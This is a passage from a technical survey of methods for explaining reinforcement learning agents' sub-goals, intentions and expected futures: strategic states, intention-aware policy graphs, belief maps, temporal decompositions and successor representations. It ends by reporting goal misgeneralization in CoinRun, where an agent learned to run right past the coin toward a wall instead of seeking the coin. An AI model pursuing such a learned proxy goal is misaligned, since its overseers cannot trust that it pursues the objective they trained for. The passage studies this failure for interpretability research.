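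For Pong, SSX had no access to the opponent's policy, so it had to get the path probabilities from simulation. The paper shows two situations, both with N = 8. In the first, the ball was heading for the upper wall and the opponent was high up. The strategic state had the agent's paddle near the bottom, which the researchers interpret as waiting to see where the opponent goes. In the second, the paddle stayed above the ball, ready to knock it downwards. It is harder to judge SSX's sub-goals here than in Four Rooms, because nobody knows in advance what the right ones are.

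Luss and colleagues also checked how much the choice of N matters in Pacman. Across runs with N between 3 and 6, Pacman's position in the top strategic state differed by 0.7 to 1.3 squares on average. Removing three random pieces of food from the starting board moved it by 0.63 squares. These shifts are small on a 10×7 board but less so in a neighbourhood that reaches only a few moves. Counting paths is the slowest part of the method. Sampling the paths halved the time and moved Pacman's position by less than one square on average.

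### Adding values to the sub-goals

SSX ranks the doors by how many paths cross them, not by how good it is to reach them. An investigator with access to the agent's value function could label each strategic state with its value, V. Suppose one door is six steps from the goal and another is ten, and the only reward is 1 for entering the goal. With a discount of 0.9, the labels would be 0.59 and 0.39, so the reader could see how much worse the second door is.

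Transitions are a safer guide than values for ordering sub-goals. One sub-goal comes before another if the policy's likely path runs from the first to the second. Ordering by rising value would work in Four Rooms, but it would reverse the sequence in Crafter, where value falls with progress.

### Testing a sub-goal that a person proposes

SSX finds states and leaves the reader to work out what they mean. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the user instead writes down what the agent might be trying to do, and the method uses recorded behaviour to estimate how likely the agent is to do it. The method doesn't need the agent's network, values or reward function.

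The method starts from a policy graph whose states come from user-defined descriptions, such as "holding soup". Counts of recorded moves give P(s′,a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in s′.

A "desire" is the user's hypothesis, made up of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in those states. In a cooking game, the desire to serve soup covers every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and the action is "interact". The user can quickly check whether the hypothesis is plausible by measuring how often the agent is in one of these states and how often it takes the action there.

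Most states are not in S_d, so the method also computes an "intention", I_d(s), which is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire from state s. It is the total probability of all the paths that lead to fulfilment, and it satisfies

I_d(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · I_d(s′), if s is outside S_d

I_d(s) = P(a_d|s) + Σ P(s′, a ≠ a_d|s) · I_d(s′), if s is in S_d

with both sums over the possible next states s′. This is almost the same calculation as h(s), the probability of reaching a destination, except that the target is an action taken in certain states. The algorithm works backwards from S_d and passes each state's probability to the states that lead to it.

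In the running example, suppose the agent takes the corridor from A with probability 0.9 and the bridge with probability 0.1, and the user proposes the desire to step into the goal from D. Then I_d is 1 at D and C, 0.9 at A and 0 at B. Unlike V, I_d has no discount, so it doesn't shrink with distance.

The desire counts as fulfilled when the agent takes the action, whatever happens next. If the user proposed stepping forward from B, I_d(B) would be 1, even though three in ten steps from B end in the pit. Desires that require a particular change of state, such as crossing a finish line, would avoid this problem. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues mention such desires but use action-based ones.

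### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

The method attributes an intention to the agent only where I_d(s) reaches a commitment threshold set by the user. Raising the threshold makes the attributed intentions more likely to be fulfilled but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

To answer "What do you intend to do?", the method lists every desire whose probability in the current state is at least the threshold. At A, with a threshold of 0.5, it reports the desire to enter the goal from D, which has a probability of 0.9.

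The method answers "How?" by moving repeatedly to the successor with the highest I_d until the agent can fulfil the desire. In this example, the path is A, C, D and then the step into G. Like value ascent, this rule may follow a lucky transition that the agent rarely experiences. A second version samples paths according to their probabilities and records which succeed and which fail. A path fails when I_d drops below the threshold.

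To answer "Why this action?", the method compares I_d now with its expected level after the action. Taking the corridor raises I_d from 0.9 to 1, so the action furthers the desire. If an action lowers I_d on average but sometimes raises it, the method can present the action as a gamble and report the chance and size of a rise. Taking the bridge always lowers I_d to 0, so the method classes the move as unintentional if this is the only desire on the list. But the bridge also leads to the goal seven times in ten, so an action classed as unintentional may still serve a purpose the user didn't list.

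### Results from a simulated kitchen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents share a kitchen. An agent puts three onions in a pot, waits for the soup to cook, collects it with a dish and delivers it. They used five kitchen layouts and several pairs of agents. One pair trained together with PPO, the actor-critic method also used in the Crafter study. In another, a PPO agent had learned to work with an agent that imitates human players. A random agent served as a baseline. The researchers built each policy graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The desires they proposed were to serve soup, to start filling an empty pot and to add onions to a pot already in use.

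In one example, an agent is holding a dish and facing a pot of finished soup. The method rates the agent's intention to serve soup at 0.82. To explain how the agent would do this, it lists the steps: interact to collect the soup, go right, go down, and interact again to deliver it. The intention rises to 0.89 after the move right and to 1 after the move down.

Results varied widely. In a layout that confines each agent to its own side of the kitchen, the best case was a PPO agent that had an attributed intention 77% of the time, at a threshold of 0.5. On average, those intentions had a 91% chance of coming true, a figure computed by averaging I_d over the graph's own states rather than by counting outcomes in new episodes. As a separate check, the researchers built a new agent that picks its actions from the graph's probabilities, and it scored about 20 points less than the original pair's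 395. For the PPO agent trained with the human imitator, an agent built the same way lost all of the original pair's 108 points in this layout, so the intentions attributed to that PPO agent deserve much less trust.

In the simplest layout, the method attributed an intention to agents that specialized in delivering soup only about 15% of the time, which the researchers explain by idleness. The low figure may also be partly due to the algorithm's way of avoiding endless loops, which is to stop tracing a path backwards when the path's probability falls below a cutoff, usually 0.0001. The PPO agent's graph in this layout has about 2.1 bits of uncertainty per step, so a typical path falls below the cutoff after roughly seven steps. Without the cutoff, an agent that repeatedly delivers soup would have an intention near 1 almost everywhere. The cutoff limits the method to nearby sub-goals, much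 as N does for SSX, but it also makes I_d rise as the agent gets closer, and the "how" rule depends on that rise.

Gaps in the attributed intentions can be informative. In one episode, the PPO agent trained with the human imitator had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. Both pots held finished soup, but the other agent kept passing onions over the counter instead of a plate. Later, the PPO agent held soup beside the serving area but kept interacting with an onion on the counter instead of delivering the soup. This state had never occurred in the recorded data.

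*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to 830 recordings of a self-driving car, each about 20 seconds long. Its list of desires includes unsafe ones, such as failing to brake for pedestrians, so a high intention to fulfil one of these can serve as a warning. Because the recordings don't include the colour of traffic lights, the desire to stop at a light treats every light as red.

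Using both methods would address a weakness in each. SSX can find a sub-goal that nobody expected, but it cannot name the sub-goal or give the probability that the agent will reach it. An intention-aware graph does both, but only for desires the user has listed. In the divided kitchen, one agent could reach neither the pots nor the serving area, so none of the proposed desires explained its behavior. An investigator could run SSX first, work out what the strategic states have in common, and then add that to the list of desires.

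### Bottlenecks and pursued sub-goals

An agent may pass through a state often because there is no other way to go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines bottleneck states as those that many paths between different starting points and goals must cross. Researchers look for bottlenecks to help agents learn. Luss and colleagues argue that strategic states are different because they come from the policy being explained, while bottlenecks come from random walks through the environment.

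The difference is smaller than this suggests. As defined above, SSX's count treats a path with a probability of one in a million the same as a near-certain one. Suppose an agent wanders through Four Rooms at random. The most likely path between two squares is the shortest one, and every path out of a room still crosses a door. SSX would therefore pick out the doors for this agent too, even though it has no destination. The paper mentions a variant that weights each path by its likelihood, which would better reflect where the agent goes. Even in the original version, the ranking of the doors can depend on the policy. The Pacman results are better evidence of this dependence, because the EAT and HUNT policies play in the same maze and have different strategic states.

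Intention-aware graphs have the same problem. In Overcooked, even the random agent had attributed intentions with a high chance of coming true, in states where random moves tend to fulfil a desire eventually. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in such states in the simplest layout, but a high I_d alone is still not evidence of an aim.

One remedy is to measure how much the agent's choices could have mattered. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) defines an agent's scope of agency, which reflects the difference in the chance of reaching an outcome between the best and worst policies for reaching it. At C in the running example, the agent has only one action, so every policy reaches D and the scope is zero. Going from C to D is therefore no evidence that the agent is aiming for D. At A, the corridor always leads to D and the bridge never does, so the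 agent's choice is evidence of whether it is aiming for D. The paper's "intention quotient" measures how close the agent's policy is to the best one for reaching the outcome, and an agent that usually takes the corridor scores highly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls an agent committed if, from some point on, its quotient stays high until the outcome is achieved or becomes impossible.

But the agent that takes the corridor would score just as highly for C as for D. Every trip down the corridor includes both, so the agent's behaviour in this environment can't show which one it is aiming for, if either. The investigator has to change the environment to separate them.

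In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intent in a way that shows what to change. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

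The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were already there. A bottleneck can therefore be a sub-goal the agent pursues, if passing through it helps the agent reach its goal. Suppose a lamp hangs over C. Every trip down the corridor passes under it, so a path count would include "being under the lamp". The lamp was incidental if the agent still takes the corridor after someone moves it. If someone opens a safe passage from A straight to G and the agent takes it, C and D mattered only as a way to reach G.

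If the agent ignores the new passage, the result is ambiguous, because D might matter to it for some other reason or it might not have learned to use the passage. An agent with a table of action values has no learned value for an action that didn't exist during training. Ward and colleagues can infer intentions from behaviour only by assuming that the agent adapts when doing so would increase its reward, and a fixed policy often doesn't. Retraining the agent with the passage open would remove this ambiguity, but it would produce a new policy, whose route would show what the reward makes worthwhile rather than what the original agent was aiming for.

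The Door-Key results have this limitation. They compare two separate agents, and the key is a strategic state for the one trained with a locked door but not for the one trained with an unlocked door. A more direct test would put the first agent in a room where the door is already unlocked. If it went straight through, that would suggest it had been collecting the key to open the door. If it still fetched the key, habit would be a possible explanation. If the agent had been trained on a mixture of locked and unlocked doors from the start, unfamiliarity would be a less likely explanation for a detour to the key.

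## What values alone cannot reveal, and how to learn the missing future

Path counts and intention graphs describe where a policy goes, but not which future the agent's value estimates were based on. The policy's path can differ from that future, as it did for the agent that learned about the bridge from three lucky crossings. Yau and colleagues argue that an investigator cannot recover that future from the values alone, so the training process has to record it.

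### Two futures with the same value

Yau and colleagues' proof uses a tiny problem with no randomness and no discounting. From the starting state s₀, action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂, with no reward for either. In s₁, a₀ gives a reward of 2 and a₁ gives 1. In s₂, the rewards are swapped. The agent can collect 2 either way, so Q(s₀,a₀) = Q(s₀,a₁) = 2. An investigator who knows only that V(s₀) = 2 cannot tell whether the agent expects to pass through s₁ or s₂. They state this as a theorem about every Markov decision process with more than one optimal policy.

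The same tie appears one step later, because the best action in s₁ and the best action in s₂ are both worth 2. A model trained on earlier agents therefore cannot be used to predict the future of a new agent with similar Q-values. Longer chains of such choices make this prediction harder, since more futures then share each value.

The running example has only one best action at A, but someone who sees only the values has the same difficulty. The corridor leads to C with certainty, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An action that led to D with probability 0.9 and to the pit with probability 0.1 would also be worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.81. A safety officer would accept the corridor but might well forbid the action that risks the pit.

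### How far the theorem reaches

Yau and colleagues' theorem covers only methods that work from the values alone, so it is too narrow to support their conclusion that no post-hoc method can produce explanations of this kind. Suppose the investigator also knows the transitions in the small problem, and knows that the agent's code takes the first action on its list when two are tied. The investigator can then predict that the agent will go to s₁ and take a₀. In general, the policy (including its rule for ties) and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each future is, and a rollout samples from those futures.

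However, a future computed this way is a forecast. For the agent trained on three lucky crossings, the forecast would include falls into the pit, which did not contribute to the value of 0.9.

An investigator who has the training data can still recover the future that the value of 0.9 reflects. She replaces the true transition probabilities with the frequencies in the data, where all three crossings end at G, and repeats the calculation. This can be done entirely after training, but it works only if training ran until the values settled. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the previous estimate, so a table that stopped learning early still contains remnants of older estimates. Many agents also discard old experience as they learn. With a deep network, even a complete record may not be enough, because the value of one state also depends on what the network learned from other states.

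### Recording the future during training

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is the belief map, a second table that the agent learns alongside Q. For each state and action, Q holds one number, while the belief map H holds a whole array of numbers, one for every state-action pair the agent might visit later. Each number is the expected count of visits to that pair, with later visits discounted. In Q-learning, the update is

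H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α · [ 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*) − H(s,a) ]

Here 1(s,a) is an array with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. This update is the ordinary Q-learning update with a count of visits in place of the reward.

In the earlier Q-learning example, α = 0.5, and every Q-value and map entry starts at 0. The first update, for the step from D into G, raises Q at D to 0.5 and sets D's own entry in the map for D to 0.5. The second update, for the step from C to D, raises Q at C to 0.225. The map for C now has 0.5 for C itself and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 for D. Only the step from D has a reward, which is 1, so multiplying each entry in the map for C by its reward and adding the results gives 0.225, the Q-value at C.

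This is an instance of the identity that makes the map useful:

Q(s,a) = Σ H(s,a)[x,b] · R(x,b), summed over all pairs of a state x and an action b

The proof is by induction. Before training, both tables contain only zeros, so the identity holds. Suppose it holds before some update. The update keeps a share 1 − α of the old map, and multiplying that share by the rewards gives (1 − α)Q(s,a). The update also adds α times the current visit, which contributes αr, and αγ times the next map, which contributes αγQ(s′,a\*). These three terms add up to the new Q-value, so the identity still holds. Yau and colleagues prove the same for Monte Carlo control, which learns from the returns of whole episodes, and for double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables.

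The identity holds after every update, even when the Q-values are badly wrong. A debugger needs this property because, when an agent's values are mistaken, the map has to show the incorrect future the agent expects.

One condition is that the current state and action must determine the reward. Stepping off the bridge at B violates this, since it pays 1 or 0 depending on luck. The usual fix is to give each outcome its own state. With separate entries for the end states, the two futures worth 0.81 have these maps:

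| Entry | Corridor | 90% chance of D, 10% chance of P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| P | 0 | 0.09 |

The entries for C and P distinguish the corridor from the gamble. The entry for D is the same in both, although the agent is certain to visit D two steps later in the corridor and has a 90% chance of visiting it on the next step in the gamble. Each entry therefore still mixes timing with probability, as a value does.

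### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

For a deep Q-learning agent, a second network estimates H, with a loss function that mirrors the one for Q. Yau and colleagues point out that the proof then fails at its first step. Both networks start with random weights, so their first outputs are unrelated. In a table, a random start does less harm because the initial errors fade and the map converges to the correct visit counts.

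The inductive step fails too. Updating a table changes one entry by a known fraction, but a training step on a network also changes its outputs for other states, and the two networks change differently. At best, we can expect them to agree approximately once both fit their training data well. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to misread the agent's intention and make unnecessary or harmful corrections.

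An investigator can check the deep map by multiplying it by the rewards and comparing the result with Q. A large gap shows that the map doesn't account for the value, but a small gap is only weak evidence that the map is correct, because different maps can pass this test, as both maps in the table above would.

### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three standard tasks. One was blackjack with an endless supply of cards, where the player can only hit (take a card) or stick. To make the rewards depend on the state, they added four end states: hit and bust, stuck and won, stuck and drew, and stuck and lost. The agent played 500,000 hands.

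The comparison between the well-trained agent and the one that learned from a small, fixed store of hands starts with the player on 7 and the dealer showing 5. The second agent's map for a hit puts too much weight on going bust. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so those losses must come from later draws, which the Q-value alone would not show. In another hand, with the player on 10 and the dealer showing 7, the map for a hit shows the agent drawing until its total is high, with a peak at 20 because so many cards are worth 10.

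In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It sees only which of 162 bins the system's continuous positions, speeds and angles fall into. The belief map was much more spread out than the path the agent followed in simulation. Cartpole has no randomness, so repeating a simulation gives the same path. But the system is chaotic, so the many slightly different situations that share a bin soon diverge, and the map averages over all of them. A forecast from the exact starting position would not show this uncertainty.

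The taxi agent picks up a passenger on a small grid and delivers them to a destination. Early in the trip, the map showed several possible routes on top of one another, including both the outward and the return journey. As the trip went on, only the shortest path to the goal remained. The researchers could read the maps from deep Q-learning agents in a similar way.

They also subtracted the map for one action from the map for another to show what each choice would change. In one taxi state, the best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes, a real example of the ambiguity in the theorem. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck. In the running example, subtracting the bridge's map from the corridor's leaves −0.3 × 0.81 = −0.24 at the pit. The comparison of most probable paths left out this danger. For the agent with three lucky crossings, the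 same subtraction leaves 0 at the pit, so an engineer can see at once that the pit is missing from its experience.

The evidence is strongest for tabular agents, where the researchers recovered the Q-values from the maps and, in cartpole, found them identical to the originals apart from rounding errors. For the deep agents, they relied on visual inspection and described the maps contrasting two actions as "noticeably fuzzier".

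Size is a further obstacle. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, so a Q-table needs 3,000 numbers and a full belief map needs 9 million. Yau and colleagues say that the method suits problems small enough for tables. For larger problems, they suggest mapping human concepts instead of states. A chess program's map could then show that a move will lead to a pinned knight. In 2023, Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi divided the future more coarsely by adding critics that each estimate the part of a Q-value due to one set of state transitions. A critic for the transitions into the pit would be far smaller than a full map, but someone has to decide beforehand to track those transitions.

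### An older map with a different purpose

Belief maps closely resemble the successor representation, which Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how to learn from experience in a navigation task. For a given policy, it records the discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each future state:

M(s,s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) ], summed over time steps t from a start in s

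*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives a formula for value that multiplies the time spent in each state by the average reward the policy earns there, then adds up the results.

Researchers have mostly wanted this representation for learning, because it separates where the agent goes from the rewards it receives. If someone moves the reward, the agent can compute new values from the old map, as *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* explains. But if a corridor is blocked, the old map would still lead the agent through C and D until it had learned the new layout.

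*Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* uses a version that starts from a state and an action. Its update averages over the actions the agent might take next, whereas a belief map for Q-learning follows the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning uses that same action in its own target, so following it keeps the map consistent with Q. In the mouse study, only the shelter carries a reward, so an action's value is the map's entry for the shelter multiplied by that reward. The other entries could take any values without changing Q, so they cannot be recovered from Q alone, which is consistent with the ambiguity theorem.

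An investigator can learn a successor representation for a trained policy by watching it act. This post hoc representation summarizes what the policy does in the environment, but it may not account for the agent's Q-values. It also doesn't show when the agent will be in a given state, because it sums the probabilities of being there over all time steps, as the derivation in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* shows. Two later methods keep the time steps separate.

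### Predicting the next N rewards

The first is Temporal Reward Decomposition, from Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. It replaces the single Q-value with a list:

q(s,a) = ( E[r₁], γE[r₂], …, γᴺ⁻¹E[r_N], everything after step N )

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step. As with reward components, the entries add up to Q(s,a), but nobody can recover them from the total.

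In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The lists also show when each reward arrives. Flying down gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, and flying up gives four zeros and then 3.26. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

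The method trains the list with a separate target for each entry. The first entry's target is the reward the agent just received. Each later entry's target is γ times the preceding entry in the next state's list, using the list for the action with the largest total. The last entry covers all reward beyond the horizon, so its target combines the final two entries of that list. When Towers and colleagues trained only the total, with the usual Q-learning loss, the entries didn't converge to the right rewards. Value ambiguity explains this failure, because two lists with the same sum give the same loss.

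Long horizons need long lists, but letting each entry cover several steps shortens the list. For example, thirty steps take thirty entries at one step each but only six at five steps each, though the timing is then less precise.

Towers and colleagues added the method to agents that already played the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. They didn't alter those agents directly. A new network with the longer output learned first from the original agent's stored experience, for a million steps, and then from four million steps of play, with a penalty for departing from the original's choices. The average scores for one setting, with N = 25, were:

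| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1324.0 | 1444.0 |
| Ms Pacman | 2433.0 | 2756.0 |

Each run took about seven hours on one graphics processor, with about 10% fewer steps per second than ordinary training. The method therefore reduces performance only slightly, if at all. But retraining produces a different agent. Its Q-values came close to the original's, yet it scored 13% higher in Ms Pacman, which suggests that it doesn't always play the same way. Its reward list reliably explains its own values, because it adds up the list to choose its actions. If the original needs explaining, replacing it with the retrained agent is better than assuming that both will receive the same future rewards. Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, accordingly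 classes the method with modified agents, separately from his methods for pretrained ones.

The lists revealed some patterns of play. In one Space Invaders position, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, about as often as it can shoot aliens. Training had clipped each reward to at most 1, so the researchers could read the expected reward at a step as the probability of scoring then. The agent was confident about the first two hits, six and fifteen steps ahead, but its expectations for the third and fourth were spread over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The agent expected a reward slightly sooner if it fired, but after that the two lists were the same, probably because an agent that doesn't fire now will fire a moment later.

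They also asked which parts of the screen affected each entry. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the reward on the next step, and the remaining bricks gained importance for the reward forty steps ahead. A saliency map for the whole Q-value would have blended these two effects.

A reward list leaves out the states. For the corridor it would be 0, 0 and 0.81, which shows that the reward comes on the third step but not that the agent passes through C and D on the way. The list for the gamble on D is 0 and 0.81, so reward lists do distinguish the gamble from the corridor.

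### Predicting outcomes for a finished policy

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) goes beyond rewards. The user chooses an outcome, which may be a reward or an event such as falling into a pit, and the method estimates its expected amount at each future step. For an event, the outcome is 1 if it happens at that step and 0 otherwise, so the expected amount is a probability. Writing E_h(s,a) for the expected outcome h steps after taking action a in state s, the calculation is

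E₁(s,a) = the expected outcome on the next step

E_h(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) · Σ π(a′|s′) · E_{h−1}(s′,a′), summed over next states s′ and actions a′

The expected outcome three steps from now is the expected outcome two steps from the next state, averaged over the possible next states and actions. Each estimate therefore builds on the one for the previous horizon, up to a limit the user sets. If the outcome is the reward, discounting the estimates and adding them up gives the part of the value that comes from rewards within that limit.

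For the running example, the method should produce these probabilities:

| Action at A | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | neither | neither | goal 1 |
| bridge | neither | goal 0.7, pit 0.3 | – |
| leap | pit 0.9 | goal 0.1 | – |

The table shows distance and risk separately, whereas each of the values 0.81, 0.63 and 0.09 combines them. It also covers actions the policy would never take, because the learning method can use data from behaviour other than the policy's own. A user can therefore compare the chosen action with a rejected one.

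Kim and colleagues said they preferred simulation to either of these decompositions because the decompositions require retraining the agent. That is true of Temporal Reward Decomposition with a Q-learning agent, which uses its value estimates to choose actions, but not of Temporal Policy Decomposition, which can learn its estimates off-policy for a finished policy without changing it. This still takes a further round of training, which has to cover every future step up to the horizon. With a good simulator, a few hundred rollouts could be enough to answer a question about a single state. Learned estimates make more sense when many people will ask about many states, or when only recorded data are available.

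Those data determine whether the estimates forecast what will happen or describe the future that the agent's value is based on. The estimated chance of reaching the pit would be 0.3 using crossings in the real environment, but 0 using only the three lucky crossings. The equations are the same in both cases, so a published explanation should state where the transitions came from.

Temporal Reward Decomposition could work similarly for an actor-critic agent. Towers and colleagues give a version for V, and an investigator could train a new critic of that kind without changing the actor. The list would then describe the rewards the policy can expect, not the original critic's estimates.

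### When the average future is not a path

It is tempting to read a row of predictions from left to right as a route. Suppose an agent has three possible routes. It goes through K and then M with probability 0.4, through L and then N with probability 0.35, and through L and then O with probability 0.25. The predictions for each step are:

| Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|
| K 0.4, L 0.6 | M 0.4, N 0.35, O 0.25 |

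Joining the most likely state at each step gives L and then M, a route the agent never takes, because M comes only after K. Every probability in the table is correct, but the table doesn't show how the steps depend on one another, because the method estimates each time step separately.

Averaging numerical outcomes can even produce an outcome that never occurs. If a taxi drives around a building on the left half the time and on the right the other half, its average position is inside the building.

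Reward lists have the same problem. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and an agent's expected reward is 0.5 at step 23 and 0.5 at step 24. The agent may be certain to score exactly once, and equally likely to do so at either step. Or it may have an even chance of scoring at both steps or at neither. Both cases give the same list and the same Q-values, but in the second the agent gets no reward half the time.

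Belief maps and successor representations also average over routes. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. At the fork, the policy turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and left with probability 1/3. The ordinary map is an average of three maps, one for each choice, weighted by these probabilities, and no single trip looks like that average.

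For a single trip that visits each square once, the map shows the order of the squares, because each square's weight is 0.9 times that of the one before. The weights in the blend don't reliably show the order. If the first square on the right has a weight of 0.5, the next three have 0.45, 0.405 and 0.365, and the first square on the left has 0.333. Sorting the squares by weight would therefore produce a path that goes four squares into the right arm and then jumps to the left one.

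As a remedy, Wiltzer and colleagues propose learning a collection of maps, each representing a different way the future might go. Their model uses a fixed number of maps with equal weights. Six would be enough for the maze, with one for turning back, three for going right and two for going left. Each map is a generative network that samples future states. Training needs the policy's transitions but no rewards, so an investigator can apply the method to a finished policy.

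In principle, the policy's transition probabilities contain all this information, and one could sample rollouts from a learned model instead. Wiltzer and colleagues argue that errors in such a model accumulate over a rollout, whereas their maps avoid this by predicting distant states directly. But the maps have equal weights, so each one in a collection of ten represents a tenth of the agent's futures, and none can represent only a fall that happens once in a hundred trips.

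## Where path explanations break down for deep policies

A table keeps a separate value for every state, so an investigator can see which entries training never updated. A deep network computes all its values from shared weights and returns a value for any input, so the value alone doesn't show whether training covered similar states.

### Errors in states the agent seldom visits

Suppose ten states can follow the current one, each with a true value of 0.7, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.85 on average. Value ascent moves to the successor with the highest estimated value, so here it picks the state the critic overestimates most. Errors tend to be largest where training data are scarce, so the path drifts towards states the agent seldom visits. A Q-learning agent also picks the highest estimate, so it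 may go there too, and a rollout would show this. An actor-critic agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so the error misleads the reader without affecting what the agent does.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a platform game in which a coin is the only reward. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then gave the agent's critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's average value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

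Reaching the end of a level gives no reward if the coin isn't there, so the high values at empty ends were wrong. The critic's lack of response to a coin halfway along is less clearly an error. V estimates the reward the agent will collect rather than the reward available to it, and this agent usually ran straight past such coins.

An investigator can count how often the agent visited each state and leave rarely visited states off the map. Comparing the critic's estimate for a doubtful state with rollouts from that state is more reliable. Training several critics and marking the states where their estimates differ takes less computation than rollouts when the explanation is produced, but critics trained on the same levels can share a mistake. For example, if the coin was always at the end of those levels, the critics could all learn to overvalue the end.

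### A critic that disagrees with the policy

Langosco and colleagues also built CoinRun levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. The agent still kept moving right, and it went through the wall all 114 times it got there. If it had been seeking the states the critic valued most, it would have stopped just before the wall or come back after passing through.

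Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value being at the wall and the policy had learned to move right, and that neither had learned to seek the coin. On the training levels, heading for the coin, heading for the wall and moving right all produce the same run, so training did not force the two networks to learn the same goal. A value-guided path in the altered level would end at the wall, where the policy does not stop. For the same reason, findings about a critic alone, as in the Crafter study, don't establish what the policy will do.

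As with value ascent, the solution is to have the actor choose every move on the path. If the reader also wants values, the investigator can train a new critic on the fixed policy's runs in the new levels, but its values would support only a forecast.

### When the same view leads to different actions

Using V(s) and π(a|s) assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the agent's choice, but an agent with a memory can receive the same observation twice and act differently each time.

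*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents of this kind in ForageWorld, a simulated wilderness of 96×96 squares. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, but it sees only the 9×11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena. Its recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in a hidden state of 512 numbers, which it uses to compute both the policy and the value. An agent trained without this memory often got trapped in small loops and survived for much less time.

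They also fitted a statistical model to the agents' choices of which food patch to revisit. The agents tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and to avoid patches where they had met more predators. This history may not be visible when the agent sets off, so two identical views can have different values and lead to different actions.

Suppose an agent reaches a crossroads 100 times. It goes east the 60 times it has earlier seen food there, and west the other 40. Its memory determines the choice every time, but a policy graph with one node for the crossroads gives it a 60% chance of going east, as if the choice were random. Rollouts have the same fault if the investigator restores the agent's position but starts it with an empty memory, because they then show what a newly arrived agent would do.

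Rollouts can be fixed by saving and restoring the hidden state along with the state of the environment. Graphs are harder to fix. Grouping steps by hidden state would separate the two kinds of visit to the crossroads, but each node would be defined by 512 unlabelled numbers. Grouping them by a feature such as "has seen food to the east" would make the graph much easier to read, but someone would have to guess that the feature matters.

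### Compressing what the agent sees

A graph also needs states that recur, and an agent that receives images may rarely receive the same image twice. One of Langosco and colleagues' agents controls a mouse looking for cheese in a randomly generated maze. It receives the whole maze as a 64×64-pixel colour image, or 12,288 numbers, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right.

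In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what this agent does when the cheese is outside the training block. They sampled 10,000 mazes and described each by a few distances. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the block and the mouse had to choose between going to the cheese and going to the corner, at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

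Next they tried to predict the outcome using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions, and three features of the maze:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The predictions were right in 82.4% of the held-out mazes, while always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right in 71.4%. A summary of the policy that recorded only these features would therefore be wrong about more than one maze in six.

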